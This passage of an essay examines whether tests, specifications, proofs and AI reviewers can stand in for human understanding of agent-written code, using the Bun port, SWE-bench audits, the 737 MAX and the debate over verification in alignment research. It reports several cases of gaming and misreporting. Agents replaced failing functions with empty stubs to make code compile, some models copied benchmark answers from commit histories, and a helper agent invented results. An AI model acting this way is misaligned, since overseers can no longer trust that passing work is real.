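Mehra and colleagues designed SHIELD to stay out of the developer's way, since people soon ignore a tool that constantly interrupts them. But a developer with a deadline can also ignore a queue. The lessons depend entirely on the agent's account of its own reasons, which may be wrong.

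The SHIELD demonstration is similar to the refund job. An agent fixes how a payment system retries messages, so that the system waits longer after each failure and varies the delay. SHIELD then asks the developer to explain the idea behind the change and teaches her what she missed. This lesson could help her understand retries in general, and might even prompt her to ask the bank whether repeating a payment is safe.

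SHIELD is an early prototype that works with Claude Code. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from demonstrations to people inside Accenture. They have not yet tested whether developers learn anything from it, but they plan to study its effects on learning and productivity. To answer Bainbridge's concern, they would have to give SHIELD to one group of developers but not another, wait several months, and then ask both groups to find a fault without the agent's help.

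## Checks that stand in for understanding

Companies already use tests, specifications, formal proofs and AI reviewers to check code that nobody has studied closely. Each compares the code with an external standard, such as an expected result or a written rule. An engineer can run the check without understanding the system, but somebody has to supply the standard.

### Tests and the port of Bun

Tests replaced a lot of code reading in May 2026, when AI agents translated a large program called Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs and packages programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in Zig, and by 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Programmers using Zig must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust rules out many of these mistakes before the program runs.

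The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he had an interest in a good result. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express the patterns of the Zig code in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a written guide.
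2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They ran Bun's tests and repeated the cycle of writing and reviewing for each failure, until every test passed on all six platforms.

Bun's developers had already written the tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. The tests checked Bun's behavior, so they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one platform, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Over about five years, the team had put much of its knowledge of how Bun should behave into tests that a computer could run.

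The new version still had 19 known regressions, faults that the old version didn't have. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the original carried out a necessary step inside a safety check. Rust removes that kind of check from the version users receive, so the step disappeared too. In another case, an agent left in a placeholder number, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, though evidently no test had.

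Another test failed although the new version was better. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version ran out of working space at that depth. The Rust version needed less space and read the file. To interpret the failure, someone had to know why the old version had returned an error.

Passing tests also depended on supervision. When Sumner asked the agents to make each part compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions to stop this, and before accepting the port he checked that the tests were running. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the program file on his own computer.

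The port shows how much good tests can do, but the conditions were favourable. Agents could consult the Zig code whenever the tests didn't answer a question. Sumner had built the original, and he had the agents keep its structure so that his team could still navigate the code.

Agents could probably port the refund job safely too. A faithful translation would attempt each payment once because the original does, even if nobody involved knew why. Adding the requested retry is different because it would introduce new behaviour, and nothing in the old code or its tests shows whether that behaviour is right.

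### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

New behaviour needs new tests, and these are hard to get right even for experts who can see the finished solution. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that AI companies have used to compare coding agents. An agent receives a written issue and the code from before the project fixed that issue. Its solution counts if it passes tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

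That screening missed many flawed problems, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company picked 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, a solution could pass the tests only if it was written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe. For example, one project had fixed three faults in a single change, and the tests covered all three, but the agent got a description of only one.

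OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It comes to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The results probably differ partly because the auditors disagreed about how much a competent programmer should infer from a vague issue.

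OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and it benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. But some of the flaws it reports can raise models' scores. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. An agent can also pass without working out a solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' commit histories.

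If a company accepts code because it passes the tests, a test that checks too little is usually more dangerous than one that is too strict. Somebody looks into it when a test rejects a good change, but a bad change that passes goes to users.

### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

A change can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know which were which.

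They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore adjusted the agents' results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

adjusted rate = share that maintainers would accept ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the agents' test pass rate. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

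Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they were too wordy or ignored the project's standards, some because they broke other code, and some because they didn't fix the original problem even though the tests had passed. A project could write down many of its standards and give them to an agent. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise their work.

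The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current agents may do better. METR saw signs that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models it included.

The 68% also shows how much personal judgement goes into accepting a change. The maintainers thought about 85% of the human changes were at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections must have concerned the last details. A company that built one maintainer's preferences into its tests might reject work another maintainer would accept.

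### Specifications and the steps before them

A test usually grows out of one particular solution, which is how a function name nobody had asked for became a requirement. A specification is supposed to hold however someone builds the system. Shaw describes the steps that come before and after it. People have a need, someone describes the need as a requirement, someone turns the requirement into a specification for the machine, and programmers write code to meet the specification. The refund job could have gone through these steps as follows:

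| Step | The refund job |
|---|---|
| Need | Customers get their money back promptly, and only once |
| Requirement | Pay every approved refund |
| Specification | If the gateway doesn't reply in time, send the request again |
| Code | The agent's retry |

The code meets the specification exactly, so an engineer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The words "only once" were left out of the second row, and whoever wrote the third row assumed that the bank would ignore a repeated request. Shaw considers the step from requirement to specification particularly hard because it takes someone who understands both the world and the machine.

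People can also leave a whole part of a system out of the checks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In Shaw's summary of its first explanation, the company had validated the program in February and had released only new data since.

Some specifications can be run as tests. Zietsman (2026) recommends writing them as short scenarios, each with a starting situation, an event and a required result. One for the refund job might read:

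- *Given* a gateway that treats every request as a new refund, and an approved refund of 40 euros,
- *when* the gateway's first reply gets lost,
- *then* the customer receives no more than 40 euros.

The agent's retry would fail this scenario every time. So would a retry that another agent added years later while tidying the code, long after the engineer who knew the rule had left. But the scenario's first line states the fact that was missing from the repository, and only someone who knew how the bank works, or had thought to ask, could have written it.

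### What a proof guarantees

Tests and scenarios cover only the cases that someone has written down, whereas a formal proof can cover every permitted input. The programmer states the specification in logic and proves that the program meets it. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If the checker works correctly, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but the checker can't determine whether these describe the real world.

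In the refund job, let *r* be the amount of a refund and *n* the number of requests for it that reach the gateway. There are two possible rules for what the customer receives:

- If the gateway ignores repeats, the customer receives *r* whenever *n* is at least 1.
- If the gateway treats every request as new, the customer receives *n* × *r*.

Under the first rule, a programmer could write a valid proof that the agent's version never overpays, and the checker would accept it. But the real gateway follows the second rule, so after a lost reply, *n* is 2 and the customer receives 2 × 40 = 80 euros.

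A proof does have an advantage over the test with the fake gateway. To prove that the retry is safe, the programmer has to state the assumption that the gateway ignores repeated requests. In the test, that assumption is in the code of the fake, where a reviewer may never look. A reviewer who sees it in the proof's list of assumptions knows what to ask the bank. The original job doesn't need this assumption to avoid paying twice, because it sends only one request.

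In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, discussed it and used the result in their own work, not just because a proof exists. This process is also how mathematicians find mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, and De Millo and his co-authors expected that hardly anyone would read them. They also pointed out that people's requirements are informal while programs are formal, so at some point a person has to translate one into the other without a proof.

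Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that computers can now check the steps, so it no longer matters much that they are too dull to read. This answers the first argument but not the second, because people still have to read the proved statement, with its definitions and assumptions, and decide whether it is the right one. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added the objection that a proof is about a mathematical description of a program, while users depend on a physical machine that may not match it.

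Experience with compilers shows both the value and the limits of such checks. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of correctness for most of its central stages. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and several other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found faults in the middle stages of all the other compilers but not in CompCert's. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

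A compiler suits this method unusually well because the language definition already specifies what its output must do. Few business systems have a comparable specification. Shaw advises engineers to decide how much confidence they need in each property of a system, considering how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice it in time. The refund job moves money at two in the morning while nobody is watching, so proving that it never pays twice might be worth the effort, though proving that its log messages are correct probably wouldn't be.

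### AI reviewers and unwritten rules

Having an AI model review code takes much less preparation than proving the code correct, since a team only has to supply the code and ask the model to find faults. Zietsman tested how well models review code without a specification by planting one bug in each of several short functions and having models review every function five times.

The first five bugs were textbook errors, such as getting leap years wrong at the turn of a century. Claude found every one in every review. Each of the next five functions broke a rule of some trade, and the code didn't mention the rule. Claude always found three of these bugs and found a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the last, which was in a function that estimated interest rates using the wrong method for bond markets. In all five reviews of that function, Claude raised a concern about sorting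 instead and declared the code correct.

For a third set of functions, Zietsman used four AI tools from different companies. The table shows how many reviews out of five found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the trading day for gas begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can't be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
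| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The planted fuel bug swapped the required reserves for jet and piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code. This is worse than saying nothing, because a person who doesn't know the rule would probably take the review as confirmation.

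Small clues in the code greatly affected the results. Amazon Q found the gas-trading bug in all five reviews when the code contained an unused line that hinted at the answer, but in only two after Zietsman removed the line. In the first run of the second set, the comments above the functions stated the trade rules, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. Zietsman concluded that this run had really tested the value of a specification, and repeated the reviews without the comments.

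These are small experiments by one researcher, who chose the bugs to test a theory. Claude proposed the design. Zietsman's scenarios caught every bug, but they were written for bugs whose location was already known, so this result is little evidence of how many faults a team's specifications would catch. The rules in the table are all public, so a model could have learned them in training. Zietsman notes that the most serious case is a rule that exists only inside a company, and a public experiment can't test that. The bank's treatment of repeated refunds is very close to this case.

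### AI reviewers and plausible mistakes

Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents really produce. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used real ones in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They took 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a popular web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but after stricter tests and a further check of the results, 55 were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but could not access the internet.

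| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium | High | Correct changes rejected, across the three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 26 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 each time |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 33 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 2 or 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 35 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 2 to 7 of 35 |

The best setting therefore accepted 45% of the wrong changes and the worst 78%. How much this matters depends on how many of the incoming changes are wrong. Suppose that a team receives 600 changes that have passed its tests, and that 100 of them are wrong. This is about the proportion that the stricter tests found among Django changes. Opus at high effort would accept about 471 of the 500 correct changes and 45 of the wrong ones:

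471 ÷ (471 + 45) = 91%

Without a reviewer, 83% of the accepted changes would be correct. The reviewer removes more than half of the wrong changes at about 12 cents per review, which may well be worth paying for, but 45 wrong changes would still reach users.

Some of these acceptances may be defensible. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so the change could be wrong only by the standard of the project's official fix. The issue clearly required that behaviour in only six cases, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them.

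Of the 290 reviews in which a model accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. In those 111, the model had all the technical information it needed and erred, if at all, in judging whether the defect mattered. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know what the users rely on, and that information may not be in the issue.

The study has unusual weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. It also judged the 32 doubtful cases, and no person has checked its judgement. Shen and colleagues say they reviewed the analysis and the text. They changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the data, although their main conclusions about effort were the same with the original labels. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review every change, and Zhang is a member of the project.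 Both therefore have a reason to want AI reviewers to look good, which makes the finding that no setting was a strong barrier somewhat more credible.

The results may not carry over to private code either. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory, but this didn't make it a better reviewer. It accepted more of the wrong changes on issues whose fix it fully remembered, perhaps because those changes looked like the fix or because the issues were harder.

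### Shared blind spots

A team that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can add a second. If each misses 30% of defects, and one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both will miss:

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%

Now suppose that 20 defects in every 100 are invisible to both reviewers, because finding them takes a fact that neither has. Each reviewer still misses 30 in total, so each misses 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. If those misses are independent, the number that both reviewers miss is:

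20 + (80 × 0.125 × 0.125) = 21.25, or about 21%

If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the defects, and a share *b* is invisible to both, they both miss *b* + (*m* − *b*)² ÷ (1 − *b*) of the defects. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind makes little difference.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 20% of defects are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
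| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 21.3% |
| Three | 2.7% | 20.2% |

A less careful reviewer who knows different things can be more useful. If that reviewer misses half of all defects, independently of what the first reviewer misses, both will miss only 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% of them. On these assumptions, the retailer would gain more from a hurried look by someone who has dealt with the bank than from a second careful AI reviewer.

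The 20% is invented, but Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of a real figure. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 13 in common (26 × 28 ÷ 55). They had 21 in common. In the simple model above, that would mean neither could have caught about 19 of the 55 defects, or 35%. The true number may be lower, since some defects are harder than others for any reviewer, and some of the 55 may not have been defects.

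Opus and Haiku come from the same company, so they may share more blind spots than unrelated models do. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini always caught the fuel bug that Claude and Codex always missed. But Claude and Codex, which come from different companies, missed the same two bugs, and no model caught the one about medical codes. Using models from several companies can help only if at least one model has learned the rule.

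Another way to make reviewers more independent is to withhold the author's reasoning, as Sumner did in the Bun port. Each AI reviewer saw the change without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. The reviewers caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Withholding the reasoning stops a reviewer from simply adopting it, but doesn't give the reviewer any facts the author lacked. To catch this bug, the reviewers needed only general knowledge of how the software library worked.

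### The refund job with the rule written down

The agent's retry could pass all four checks. The outcome would be different if the engineer had written one sentence in the repository to explain that the job must never resend a refund automatically, because this bank pays every request it receives.

| Check | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The fake gateway ignores the repeat, and the test passes | A corrected fake pays both requests, and the test fails at 80 euros |
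| Specification | Tells the job to retry after a timeout | Forbids an automatic second request |
| Proof | Valid, but assumes that the bank ignores repeats | The programmer has to drop that assumption and can't prove the retry safe |
| AI reviewer | May warn about duplicate payments in general, but can't tell what this bank does | Can compare the retry with the rule, and will probably object |

Even if an AI reviewer warned about duplicate payments without the sentence, somebody would still have to take the warning seriously and ask the bank.

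The sentence can also go out of date. If the bank begins to recognise repeated requests, a retry becomes safe and would spare the engineer her morning comparison with the statement. All four checks would keep rejecting retries until someone who knew about the change corrected the rule.

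## What cannot be judged part by part

A company that uses tests and reviewers to check code nobody has studied assumes that checking takes less knowledge than building. This is sometimes true. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes a person who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

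### Why checking is often easier

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a number has a factor smaller than a million, the factor is the proof. Someone who checks such a proof doesn't have to trust the person who found it or know how they did it. Most researchers believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

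*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku and building a website as examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A team may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but a visitor can quickly check whether the site works. However, she can only check what it does on the pages she tries, so she won't find out whether it leaks passwords or whether anyone could repair it.

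The question is important in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because some researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed a model of delegation called HCH. In HCH, a person does a little of the work and passes smaller questions to several AI assistants. The assistants do the same, until each question is small enough to answer at once.

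Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" among five reasons for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He was more careful in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said it held for many tasks that people care about. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he uses the example of a large code base written by a language model. People would miss subtle bugs in it, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, a person could much more easily decide whether it was real. He also gives examples where checking is harder. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

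### The flaw nobody knows to look for

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong about how easy it is to check work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says he believes most of the things in his house, such as his keyboard and refrigerator, have flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaws when he bought them because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get results with flaws that they likewise fail to notice.

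Wentworth also imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app and having to check that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. He could try to have it formally proved correct, but stating what he wants in logic might take as much work as writing the code, and he might not understand his own needs well enough to do it. The person who asked for the retry in the refund job had the second problem, because she couldn't ask for protection against a danger she had never heard of.

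A defender of Christiano could fairly reply that nobody has to find every flaw alone, since security holes are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once pointed out, and a reviewer can send back work she can't follow. But confirming ten faults doesn't establish that there is no eleventh, and a reviewer sends work back only if something in it bothers her. The retry is short and clear, so it gives her no reason to send it back.

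Wentworth's evidence about household goods is only his impression, and he says that testing it properly would take a lot of research on many products. One commenter on his post had the opposite experience, and usually found clever ideas when learning more about a popular product. The commenter also points out that a buyer doesn't need the best refrigerator, only one that is worth its price. Wentworth thinks that delegating most alignment work to AI could succeed, although he doesn't expect it to.

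Another comment on the post explains why programmers often find it easier to write code than to check someone else's. An engineer writing her own code can keep to methods she understands, but when she reviews a colleague's, she has to deal with whatever methods he chose.

### When each side is right

The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. Christiano and Leike are right about a task if someone can state completely what a good result is, bad results are easy to see, and trying a result out takes little effort. Leike has called it an open question whether code would still be easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator couldn't run it. It also helps if people can undo the damage from a mistake, because they can then learn from it.

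| Task | Complete specification | Visible failure | Cheap trials | Reversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translate Bun into Rust | Nearly, since the old program still runs | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, by releasing a repair |
| Add a retry to the refund job | No | No | Only if the bank's trial system matches the live one | Partly, if customers return the money |
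| Add a flight-control function to an airliner | No | Only when the right fault occurs | In a simulator, if it is realistic | No |

One of these conditions can partly make up for another. A team with a poor specification can still release a new web page, watch what happens and withdraw it if people complain. It can't do this if the failure is silent, because nobody knows the page needs to be withdrawn. Whoever judges the flight-control function has to think of the dangerous case before it happens. Builders and experienced operators often have the knowledge to do this, but outsiders often don't.

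### Sound parts in an unsound whole

In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. The product fails. The worker who made one of the connectors can't tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

All 100 workers may also have done their jobs properly. In the refund job, the bank's gateway and the agent's retry each work as intended. An inspector could approve each separately, but together they pay the customer twice.

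Checking how parts affect each other takes much more work than checking the parts. A system with *n* parts has *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs:

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

If an engineer needed half an hour to check each part of a 20-part system and half an hour to check each pair of parts, the parts would take 10 hours and the 190 pairs would take 95. A system with 40 parts would have 780 pairs. Some faults occur only when three parts are involved, and 20 parts can form 1,140 groups of three.

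Most pairs of parts never affect each other, so a sensible engineer doesn't check them all. But she has to know the system to decide which pairs to skip, and small risks add up. Suppose each of the 190 pairs in a 20-part system has an independent 1% chance of interacting harmfully. The chance that none does is 0.99^190, or about 15%.

Designers can reduce the number of pairs to check by dividing a system into groups. If the 20 parts form four groups of five, and the groups affect each other only through agreed connections, an engineer has to check 10 pairs of parts within each group and six pairs of groups, for a total of 46. This reduction is lost if parts in different groups affect each other in a way nobody has noticed.

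Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of its individual components. Nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because the danger depends on what the rest of the plant is doing when the valve opens. She distinguishes safety from reliability because a component can meet its specification every time and still contribute to an accident.

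One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements.

Leveson therefore starts with the accident she wants to prevent and works down to the parts. For the refund job, her method would go roughly as follows:

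1. Name the loss. The retailer loses money if a customer receives a refund twice.
2. Draw what controls the process and what information comes back. The job sends requests to the bank, and the bank sends replies.
3. Ask when each command would be dangerous. Sending a request is dangerous if the bank has already paid.
4. Ask how the controller could come to give the command at that moment. The job would do so if it treated a missing reply as proof that the bank had not paid.

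An analyst who knows nothing about this bank would still think to ask it the right question. She could miss that question if she drew only the retailer's software and left out the bank. The method makes people look at the connections between parts, but somebody has to know which connections exist.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after takeoff, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that MCAS had pushed the noses down because one faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, wrongly indicated a stall.

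The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, asked an international team to review its approval process. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. One of the main findings in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function, although different people had assessed different parts of it.

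| Assessment | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS | The version for high speeds | The low-speed settings that Boeing added during flight tests |
| Boeing's analysis of combined failures | One angle-of-attack sensor lost and the other giving false readings | What a single false reading could do once the aircraft had MCAS |
| The FAA's technical review | Pieces of information from briefings and scattered documents | Key details, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabilizer |
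| The FAA board that assessed pilot training | The limited information it received | The full effect of MCAS, and the fact that information was missing |

Airline pilots knew the least about MCAS. A draft of their operating manual had described it, but Boeing removed the description around early 2016 without a formal process to make sure all the relevant specialists agreed.

Boeing's engineers had reasons for what they left out. They didn't see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. They considered high speed the critical case, so they did not revise the safety assessment when they extended MCAS to low speeds. Their analysis of combined failures already included a catastrophic case, and they did not update it when they added MCAS. But MCAS had made a less severe fault more dangerous, because a single false reading could now move the stabilizer while the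 reading's other effects on the flight deck distracted the crew.

The certification rules made this interaction easy to overlook. They required assessors to examine every changed part and every area that the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the review, even though they affected MCAS. JATR members recommended that assessors also examine the areas that affect a change.

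The pilots were part of the system too. Boeing assumed that they would react to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome an activation easily. It assumed they would correct the stabilizer after each activation, so several would be no worse than one. The preliminary accident reports suggested that neither crew had responded as Boeing expected. The FAA's guidance on reaction times was meant for test flights, where the pilot knows which fault to expect, and JATR found no studies that supported it.

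JATR believed that FAA specialists with full details of MCAS would probably have demanded a closer analysis, because it used the stabilizer in a way not foreseen when the rules were written. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This conclusion is easier to accept in hindsight, after two crashes. The team also had limited access to some information and could not see what FAA staff had learned in briefings.

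The MAX is a good example of Leveson's argument, but the case doesn't show that the aircraft was too complicated for anyone to judge. MCAS did not compare readings from several sensors and had no adequate limit on how far it could move the stabilizer. An experienced engineer who knew these two facts and what the stabilizer could do at low speed would have had good reason to object, even without understanding the engines or the wings. These few facts were in separate documents that went to separate groups.

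After the crashes, the FAA again relied on people who had not designed the system. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. This time, the FAA asked the team to evaluate the redesigned MCAS itself.

### Whether a judge must be able to build

Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory* expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. *Interactional* expertise is the ability to discuss the field as its practitioners do, without necessarily being able to do the work, and people acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time.

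Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but had never done their research. In an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006, a physicist in the field wrote seven questions for Collins and a second physicist in the field to answer. Nine physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out their colleague. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

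In related tests by Collins, Evans and others, colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, because they had always lived among people who talk about colours. People without perfect pitch could not convincingly pretend to have it, probably because they had rarely heard anyone discuss it. This difference supports the idea that interactional expertise comes from conversation.

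The physics test involved one unusually well-prepared person, and someone who can sound like a physicist may not be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one. Good written answers are also weaker evidence of expertise than they were in 2006, now that language models can write fluently about almost anything. But the result fits what Bosu and colleagues found at Microsoft, where reviewers' comments improved much more if they had reviewed a file before than if they had changed it. Both results suggest that people can learn to judge work without doing it, as long as they spend enough time with those who do. An engineer who inherits a system after its builders have left can't learn from them in this way.

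Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI, one question to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and access to rented processors for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An author of the original paper, who had already worked on the same question, then reviewed the agent's version.

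The agents did all the necessary engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper concluded from a few failed methods that no such method could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other reviewer thought the choice of experiments was bizarre. Both said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, so they could see where the agents had gone wrong. A different agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and failed in many of the same ways.

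The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism as they worked. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. This gives Leike some support, because the AI could criticise the work better than it could improve it. But the AI reviews mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight, adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that the reviewer might have rejected any paper, since the experiment included no good paper for comparison.

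AI did better at checking plain facts. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught the error before it reached the final paper. There is a definite answer to whether a number matches an experiment's log, but judging whether the experiment was worth doing depends on a standard that nobody has fully written down.

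Human experts disagree about that standard too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Most reviewers at such conferences can do the kind of research they judge, so being able to build something doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it.

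The study therefore doesn't settle whether only builders can judge. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask equally knowledgeable people who had never worked on the questions to review the papers. They might easily have rejected the papers too, since both were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit. The builders clearly contributed a sense of which objections were fatal, which an outsider with the same list of faults might lack.

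### What partial understanding has to include

An engineer could object that nobody understands any large system from end to end, and that people manage well anyway. Airliners are a strong example. No single person can explain every part of an airliner, and the people who approve one mostly didn't design it. Yet the letter introducing JATR's findings gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

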